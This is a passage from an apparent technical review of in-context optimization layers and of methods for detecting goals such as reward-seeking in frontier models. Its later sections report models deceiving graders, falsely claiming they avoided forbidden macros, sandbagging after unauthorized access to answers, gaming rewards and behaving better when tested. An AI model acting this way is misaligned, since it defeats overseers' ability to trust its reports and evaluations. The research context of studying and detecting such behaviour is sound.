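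The framework has been more useful for designing layers. *Switching Linear Attention* (Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) changes the kind of function the layer fits. The layer keeps several matrices. For each number in the output, it finds the matrix that best predicted the new value and applies most of the correction to that matrix. The same key can therefore have different values in different contexts, which a single matrix cannot represent.

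### Released models with a built-in gradient step

The clearest early case among large language models is *Kimi Linear*, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained at Moonshot AI. It has 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token, and its weights are public. The model has one layer of full softmax attention for every three KDA layers. Compared with using full attention in every layer, this reduces the memory for past keys and values by up to 75% and makes generation up to six times faster with a million tokens of context.

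In a smaller test reported in *Kimi Linear*, three KDA layers per full-attention layer also gave better validation perplexity (5.65) than full attention alone (5.77) or fifteen KDA layers per full-attention layer (5.82). The paper describes retrieval from long texts as the main weakness of purely linear attention, which agrees with MesaNet's results on recall.

Moonshot then announced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that also uses KDA (Kimi, 2026). At release, the company ranked K3 behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of K3's 93 layers are KDA layers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on November 4, 2026, keeps all 69 and changes only the other 24, where each query now attends to at most 2,048 selected positions.

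Other companies have adopted the same family of layers. Yandex's Alice AI team describe an 80-billion-parameter KDA model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). Raschka also lists GLM-5.3-Flash as a KDA model. All of these models take one gradient step per token, whereas MesaNet solves the full problem.

### Preconditioned delta rules

The delta rule uses one learning rate for every dimension of the key. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OSDN*, give each dimension its own multiplier $d_j$, a simple form of preconditioning:

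$$S \leftarrow S + \beta\,(v - Sk)\,(d \odot k)^\top$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The layer reads with the original key and writes with the rescaled one, so the fast parallel code for DeltaNet still works. After the write, the error on the same pair is

$$\Big(1 - \beta \sum_j d_j k_j^2\Big)$$

times what it was before. With a key of length 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, half the error remains if every multiplier is 1, and a quarter remains if every multiplier is 1.5. A second gradient step, at every token, adjusts the multipliers to make this remainder smaller. The forward pass thus contains one optimizer that tunes another, and both are there by design.

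In models with 340 million parameters, the change improved recall from the context by 32% relative to DeltaNet. At 1.3 billion parameters, a measure of the error left after each write fell from 0.432 to 0.265, while perplexity and general benchmarks stayed about the same. The better recall is stronger evidence than the lower error, because the multipliers adapt specifically to reduce that error. Some of the benefit may come simply from larger steps, since the second optimizer raises the multipliers of the dimensions in use until each write corrects the whole error.

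### Looped transformers as optimizers

Looped transformers can carry out an optimization over depth rather than over tokens. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers as Optimizers*, treat the vector that passes through the loop as the weights being optimized. In the simplest case, the blocks receive the state $y_l$ and output a target $t_l$, and the update is

$$y_{l+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,y_l + \eta\,t_l$$

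This update is a gradient step of size $\eta$ on the loss $-y_l^\top t_l$, with the target $t_l$ held fixed and weight decay of strength $\lambda$. If $\eta = \lambda = 1$, the target replaces the old state $y_l$, and the model is an ordinary looped transformer.

This formula explains very little about existing models. Its target is whatever the blocks output, which changes on every pass, so any repeated function fits. The looped linear models that Gatmiry and colleagues studied are a better example of a built-in optimizer, because their regression task had a fixed loss and the models kept reducing it when run for extra loops.

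The idea has more support as a guide to design. A true gradient step requires the map used to read the state to match the map used to update it, but Huang and colleagues found that the two did not match in two existing looped models. Making them match lowered the training loss and improved average accuracy on commonsense questions. The team then designed a loop, OperLoop, with weight decay, an adaptive step size and an error-correcting loss like that of the delta rule. With equal training compute, OperLoop did better on average at generative tasks than the other looped and ordinary models they tested.

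### What training still decides

The code of a KDA layer specifies its update rule, and from the rule one can write down a loss that it reduces. But this loss is defined only in terms of keys and values, and training determines what these contain and how the layer sets its learning rate and forgetting rates for each token. Von Oswald and colleagues make the same distinction for MesaNet, writing that training discovers the objectives, "though not the optimizers themselves".

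Training can make the optimizer almost irrelevant. If each new key is orthogonal to all earlier keys, the matrix returns zero for it. The error is then just the new value, and the delta rule does exactly what linear attention does. The layer works as a lookup table, much like the label lookup in the language models that Gao and Gao studied. Error correction matters only when keys repeat or overlap, and how often they do depends on the trained weights. Similarly, when $H_t + \Lambda$ in a mesa-layer is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, solving the equations only rescales the query.

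Many of these layers, including KDA, also mix each token with the few before it, so their keys and values can draw on several tokens. Wang and colleagues compare this mixing to the first half of an induction head, which ordinary transformers have to learn. The architecture can therefore provide both the pairing of neighbouring tokens and the gradient step, but not the choice of what to pair.

The loss also doesn't show what the rest of the network uses the layer for. In *Kimi Linear*, the full-attention layers receive no explicit information about token order, so the model relies on the KDA layers to provide it. Describing the KDA layers as fitting values to keys would be accurate but would leave out this role.

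## Could learned optimization be detected inside a frontier model?

An "optimizer" inside a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) could mean a procedure that fits the examples in a prompt, a search through possible plans, or a persistent goal that guides the model's choices in many situations.

Researchers can find fitting procedures in large models, sometimes just by reading the published architecture. They have also found planning in a few individual responses. No published method can establish that a model has a persistent goal, or rule one out. But recent experiments measure how strongly a model's behaviour depends on one candidate goal, getting approval from whatever grades its work.

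### Fitting, search and goals

A fitting procedure takes examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and finds the parameters $w$ that predict them best. A search over plans predicts the outcome of each possible action $a$ and picks the action whose outcome gets the highest score $U$:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w \sum_i \big(y_i - f_w(x_i)\big)^2, \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a\, U\big(\text{outcome}(a)\big)$$

The formula for fitting does not include the score $U$. Suppose a model estimates from a shop's sales records how many customers leave when prices rise. It would make the same calculation whether it then recommended the price that earns the most money or the one that keeps the most customers. Fully reverse-engineering this calculation would show what the model predicts, but not which price it would recommend.

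The squared error is an objective too, and von Oswald and colleagues call it a mesa-objective. But the data in the prompt define it, so it changes with every prompt.

A model can search without having a persistent goal. A goal is persistent if some part of $U$ stays the same across prompts, including prompts that don't mention it, so no single prompt can reveal one. When Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a line of verse around the word "rabbit", its criterion was a rhyme, which the prompt had asked for. Conversely, a model could pursue a goal consistently without any search, if it had learned a suitable action for each kind of situation during training. The goal would then summarise the model's behaviour well, but no single component would represent it.

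Finding a fitting procedure is also weak evidence about a model's goals because such procedures are so common. Evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Most of Kimi K3's layers take gradient steps because its designers built them that way, and the layers would take those steps whatever goals the model had.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that it is more useful to ask whether a transformer can make harmful long-term plans than whether it "truly" optimizes. The essay's scale starts with language models that reason step by step in a long text, followed by models that can also store plans in a memory. An AI at the upper end simulates large parts of the world and searches the simulations for the outcome it scores highest. Label lookups and regression steps fall below the lower end of the scale.

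### Is there a module to find?

The same essay argues that researchers should not expect to find a separate optimizer inside a transformer, mainly because clean search algorithms repeat one step many times. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, plays out many continuations of a game and gradually concentrates on the promising ones. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, so it would have to learn the same step again in every layer. With $n$ layers it would get about $n$ steps, and it could probably do better by using the space for heuristics, according to the essay. A network can also store many functions in the same activations, which lets one layer work on several things at once.

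The essay compares the result to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster calculates very little in that second and relies on intuitions shaped by years of explicit calculation. As partial support, it cites the neural network of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, which had a rating of 3055 without its search program. This shows that a network can play well in a single pass, but not whether it simulates moves or relies on heuristics.

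If the argument is right, optimization should increase gradually across model generations, with no clear moment at which it appears. That would give researchers time to study it, but no general tool could detect it, because search would look different in each setting. The essay predicts that networks trained on mazes, chess or the knapsack problem (packing the most valuable items under a weight limit) will not rediscover the textbook algorithms. It also predicts that a general-purpose language model will use different circuits for chess and Go, even though one search algorithm could handle both.

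The circuits found since then support parts of this, and two of them look more like mixtures of mechanisms than single modules. Label lookup in a language model with 4 billion parameters involves many dozens of attention heads, many of which matter little individually. In the chess network Leela, a late bias toward safe moves can override look-ahead.

The Sokoban network, however, does repeat one procedure, using the same small sets of weights to extend every route one square at a time. The network is recurrent, and the essay says that its arguments would need rethinking for recurrent architectures, so this is not quite a counterexample. The linear transformers trained on regression are a bigger problem for the essay. Even with five separately trained layers, their behaviour closely matched five rounds of GD++, the variant of gradient descent that also transforms its inputs. Networks without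 recurrence can therefore learn the same step several times, at least when the training task rewards nothing else.

One reader of the essay suggested that a transformer with enough layers might well learn the standard knapsack algorithm, which builds its solution in a fixed number of stages. One of the essay's authors replied that finding this would change their view quite a bit. None of these small networks can test the prediction about chess and Go, because it concerns general-purpose models.

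The limited-depth argument also applies only to a single pass through the network. A model that writes out its reasoning applies the same weights again for every token, which provides the repetition that is missing according to the essay.

### How each method can go wrong

A detection method can mistake a heuristic for an optimizer or miss a real optimizer. Knowing how it makes these errors in small networks helps researchers judge what a positive or negative result would mean for a large one.

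One approach is to give a model problems that heuristics should not be able to solve, such as puzzles that require many more steps than any in training. But the model could succeed by using a broader heuristic than the tester had in mind. The transformers that solved regression tasks on the far side of a sphere could have done so partly by reversing signs. Outsiders also usually don't know a frontier model's training data, so they can't be sure that a puzzle is new. Failure doesn't rule out learned optimization either. The Sokoban network does plan, but it failed on large boards because its activations faded along the route.

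Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* measured how often an open language model mentions in its reasoning that it may be under evaluation. The rate was about 1% in pretraining (the initial training on ordinary text). It rose with fine-tuning on example answers, fell sharply during training on preferences between answers, and rose again with reinforcement learning. The rate differed roughly twofold between two versions of the model whose only difference was about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. Earlier work by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute found that models which mention being tested appear safer than they are. A behavioural test may therefore miss a harmful goal more often as training continues.

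Probes often show the correct answer becoming easier to decode from layer to layer. Iterative improvement would produce this pattern, but so would adding up evidence from many unrelated heuristics. Untrained networks are a useful control, since some recurrent networks with random weights scored about as well as trained ones in the comparison with optimal agents. Probes also miss whatever researchers didn't decide in advance to look for. A real search might not make the final answer steadily easier to decode. It could rank a bad candidate highest until late in the process, or find the right answer and then lose it, as Leela does in its "forgotten" puzzles.

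Causal tracing, which includes ablation and activation patching, shows which components affect an output, but not why. In Leela, a later move's square affects the choice of the first move, but this could come from search or from elaborate pattern recognition. Tracing can also miss functions spread across many components if it tests them one at a time. In Qwen3-4B, removing any one of the heads that read stored labels hardly changed the answer, but removing twenty together had a large effect.

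Tracing has a more basic problem with persistent goals. Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in the quantity of interest, such as two prompts with different labels. A persistent goal is the same in every prompt, so no pair of prompts isolates it. Investigators need another contrast, such as between two stages of training or two copies of a model with different information.

Replacing part of a network with a short program is the most convincing test, but the program may match the network only on the inputs that researchers tried. It may also produce the same outputs by a different route, as gradient descent and the query-refining method of von Oswald and colleagues do on regression. A failed replacement is only weak evidence that the network contains no optimizer. The test misses any optimizer that has no short description, which is the kind that *Clarifying mesa-optimization*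 predicts. It can also miss one that does, since symbolic regression recovered Adam poorly even though Adam's formula is only a few lines long.

### What makes frontier models harder

In Sokoban, the possible plans are routes on a board, and researchers know which routes are good. In a language model, the candidates might be words, arguments, lines of code or ways of influencing a person, and researchers don't know the criterion for choosing among them. *Searching for Search*, an earlier essay that *Clarifying mesa-optimization* draws on, adds that an efficient search would work with compressed descriptions of its options. A chess player, for example, thinks about a threat to the queen rather than every legal position, and an outsider who didn't know this shorthand might not recognize the search.

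The size of frontier models makes learned optimization even harder to detect. The most detailed account of a circuit for in-context learning covers only one simple kind of task, in models with about 4 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 700 times as many.

Many of the strongest models have private weights, so outside researchers can run only behavioural tests unless the developer cooperates. When weights are public, researchers can also use probes and interventions, but they usually don't get the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) that would show when a tendency appeared.

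Optimization can also happen outside any single forward pass through the network. For example, a coding agent might write several versions of a program, run tests on each and keep the fastest one that passes. This is a search over candidates with an explicit criterion, but the test program does the scoring and the conversation history stores the results. Analyzing one forward pass would therefore show only the model writing code. The written record partly makes up for this because it is much easier to read than activations. But it can be incomplete, since models sometimes act on considerations they never write down.

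### Translating activations into words

The companies that train frontier models have full access to them, and some now use interpretability in their audits before release. A recent tool comes from Anthropic. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models to turn an activation into text and back. The first, the verbalizer $V$, receives an activation $h$ from the model under study and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor $R$, sees only this text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimizes

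$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - R(V(h))\big\|^2$$

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries of the text leading up to each activation, then penalized large departures from that starting point. After training on the summaries alone, the reconstructor recovered about 30–40% of the variation in activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly reduced this share, so the two models had probably not invented a hidden code.

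Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the tool helped explain why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, as if the model suspected that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found some that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language.

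In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 instead of the correct sum, 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature affects an output, confirmed this. References to deception appeared only at the misreported number, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

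The evidence on planning concerns the causes of a particular response. It comes from repeating the rhyme experiment on Opus 4.6. At the end of the line about grabbing a carrot, the description gave "rabbit" as the probable ending of the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit, carrot and rhyme words in the description with "mouse", "cheese" and "house". They converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, so it did not produce a complete alternative plan.

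In an experiment more relevant to goals, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The reward did appear in descriptions of its activations, along with a suspicion that this might be a test. Editing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applying the resulting difference to the activations at one position made odd answers much more common, while a random change of the same kind had less effect. The model's choice therefore depends on internal information about what earns reward. But that information came from the prompt, and the researchers describe the behaviour as brittle, so the experiment does not establish a lasting preference for reward.

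The descriptions also contain many false statements. Claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than those about names or quotations, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Researchers can check such claims against the text, but they can't check claims about what the model "thinks" this way. The verbalizer is a language model, so it could invent a plausible thought for a situation it recognizes.

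The researchers tested this for one kind of thought, the model's suspicion that it was being evaluated. Descriptions mentioned an evaluation more often when the model had more reason to suspect one, even when its written answers almost never mentioned it. The researchers counted a transcript as aware if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens referred to a test. Of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, 2 met this standard, and both were about designing evaluations. If every token carried the same independent risk of a false alarm, a rate of 4% per transcript would mean less than 0.1% per token. A risk of 1% per token would have flagged about 39% of transcripts. Scanning a whole transcript for rare signs of a goal would require similarly low error rates.

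There is less reassurance about what the tool might miss. It reads one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the reconstructor fails to recover 20–40% of the variation. A goal that influences behaviour only occasionally could be in the unrecovered part.

### What later audits report

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also describe a case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. During training, it was told to complete a task without macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added a line to its program saying it had not. The activation descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's written output never mentioned this. The model's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) describes another case, in which the model stated its reasoning. It had gained unauthorized access to the correct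 answers and deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, summarizes two more of Anthropic's system cards. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that during training the model increasingly tracked whether its environment could be exploited for reward, and that this could causally affect its behaviour. These findings show that some frontier models represent how they are graded and sometimes use that information, but not whether grading matters to them across situations.

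### Planted goals may be too easy to find

Because no one knows the true goals of a frontier model, researchers usually test detection methods on models in which they have planted an unusual trait. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and the agents did better when they had descriptions of the model's activations.

Success on planted traits may not carry over to traits that arise in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking, risky financial advice or a secret word. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. For each one, the study took 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations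 at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{\text{texts}}\big(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\big)$$

This average often revealed what the model had been trained on, though it should contain nothing recognizable if fine-tuning affected only the relevant topics. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When the researchers converted its average difference into likely words, "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the top ten. When they amplified the difference while the model wrote a joke about a barista and a physicist, the joke became about cats and coffee.

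An AI agent with this information identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only talk to the models. It was over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The traces seem to be a form of overfitting to a theme that all the training samples share. Removing them made the models worse on the fine-tuning data but better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly eliminated them, although some models then learned the intended trait less well.

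Reinforcement learning may change a model in less obvious ways. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a fixed set of interpretable features through training and found small, gradual changes, mostly to formatting features in late layers. Steering these features in the original model reproduced about 80% of the improvement from reinforcement learning, which suggests that training mainly brought out abilities the model already had. If a goal developed in the same way, through slightly stronger use of existing features, comparing activations before and after training might easily miss it.

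### Measuring reward-seeking

A persistent goal should affect behaviour across tasks, and changing what a model believes about how to achieve the goal should change what it does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this idea to study reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that tries to do what its developers want behaves the same as one that tries to please the grader when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers created cases where the two differ.

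They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles, textbooks and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain behaviour $f$ and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Their measure of reward-seeking is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

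If the documents only made $f$ more prominent, both copies would show it more often and the gap would stay near zero. If the model favored the other authority, the gap would be negative. This design also offsets some of the bias from narrow fine-tuning, because both copies are trained on documents about the same subjects.

The researchers left the grader's preference out of the prompt because capable models may recognize such a statement as a test. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with the user because the graders would reward that. An ordinary behavioural test would have counted that choice as a sign that the model was not reward-seeking.

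The main results come from intermediate checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, taken from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
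| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before any fine-tuning on documents, so the documents did not make it much more dishonest. The belief that honesty would earn reward, however, made it far more honest. Good behaviour of this kind might not last once the model stops expecting a grader to check.

The trend was similar but weaker across 14 coding evaluations with neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the models increasingly chose what the grader favored, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models with known tendencies. Three models trained to please a particular authority each showed the largest gap for that authority on short programming tasks. The average gap on one coding style rose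 from 33 to 86 points for a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety research organization, had trained to cheat on tests.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, independently tried to reproduce the trend by applying the method to Olmo 3, whose developers had published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. The grader effect did not appear. Reinforcement learning evidently does not always produce it, but these two studies can't show which difference between the models or their training explains the different results.

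The grader gap comes closer to measuring a persistent goal than anything found in a circuit, but it does not identify the mechanism. A model could produce a large gap by comparing plans by expected reward or by applying a learned rule such as "do what graders like". The gap also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. The second kind would have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they had no power over it. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something a model does on particular kinds of tasks, rather than as a fixed trait.

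### Why varied training might favour it

A model can earn high reward without considering reward. In the extreme case, it could memorize a good action for every training situation. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to work out when training would favour reward-seeking instead. In it, each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or relies on a skill specific to that task. Both approaches can eventually earn full reward, and whichever earns more becomes more common. Practice in one training environment also helps in others, and how much it helps depends on how similar they are.

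Transfer between tasks favors strategies that work on all of them. Suppose a developer can run 100 rounds of practice. For a general strategy, each round on one task also counts as a tenth of a round on every other task, while for a task-specific skill it adds nothing on other tasks. The table shows the total practice each approach receives per task.

| Number of tasks | Rounds on each task | Task-specific skill | General strategy |
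|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 10.9 |

With 100 tasks, the general strategy gets almost eleven times as much practice as each specific skill. In *Physics of RL*'s simulations, reward-seeking could win even if it was very rare at the start, as long as training was varied enough.

This conclusion depends on assumptions that the essay calls strong and unrealistic. Reward-seeking must give better results on average at the start and transfer at least as well as the specific skills. For simplicity, the model also assumes that getting better at a task by other means does not help the reward-seeking approach. If it did, reward-seeking would win more easily. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also generalizes well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training may therefore favour many kinds of general abilities, most of them desirable.

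*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so researchers can measure effects they previously argued about in words. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework on several training setups and models. Such measurements could help test whether varied training favours reward-seeking.

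The framework concerns how often a trait appears, not how a network produces it, but it could still make the search inside the network easier. If reward-seeking rose sharply between two checkpoints, investigators could look for what changed between them instead of searching a finished model for an unknown goal. Olmo 3's checkpoints are public, so anyone could make this comparison. The rise was large in o3, but outside researchers would need OpenAI's cooperation to compare its checkpoints.
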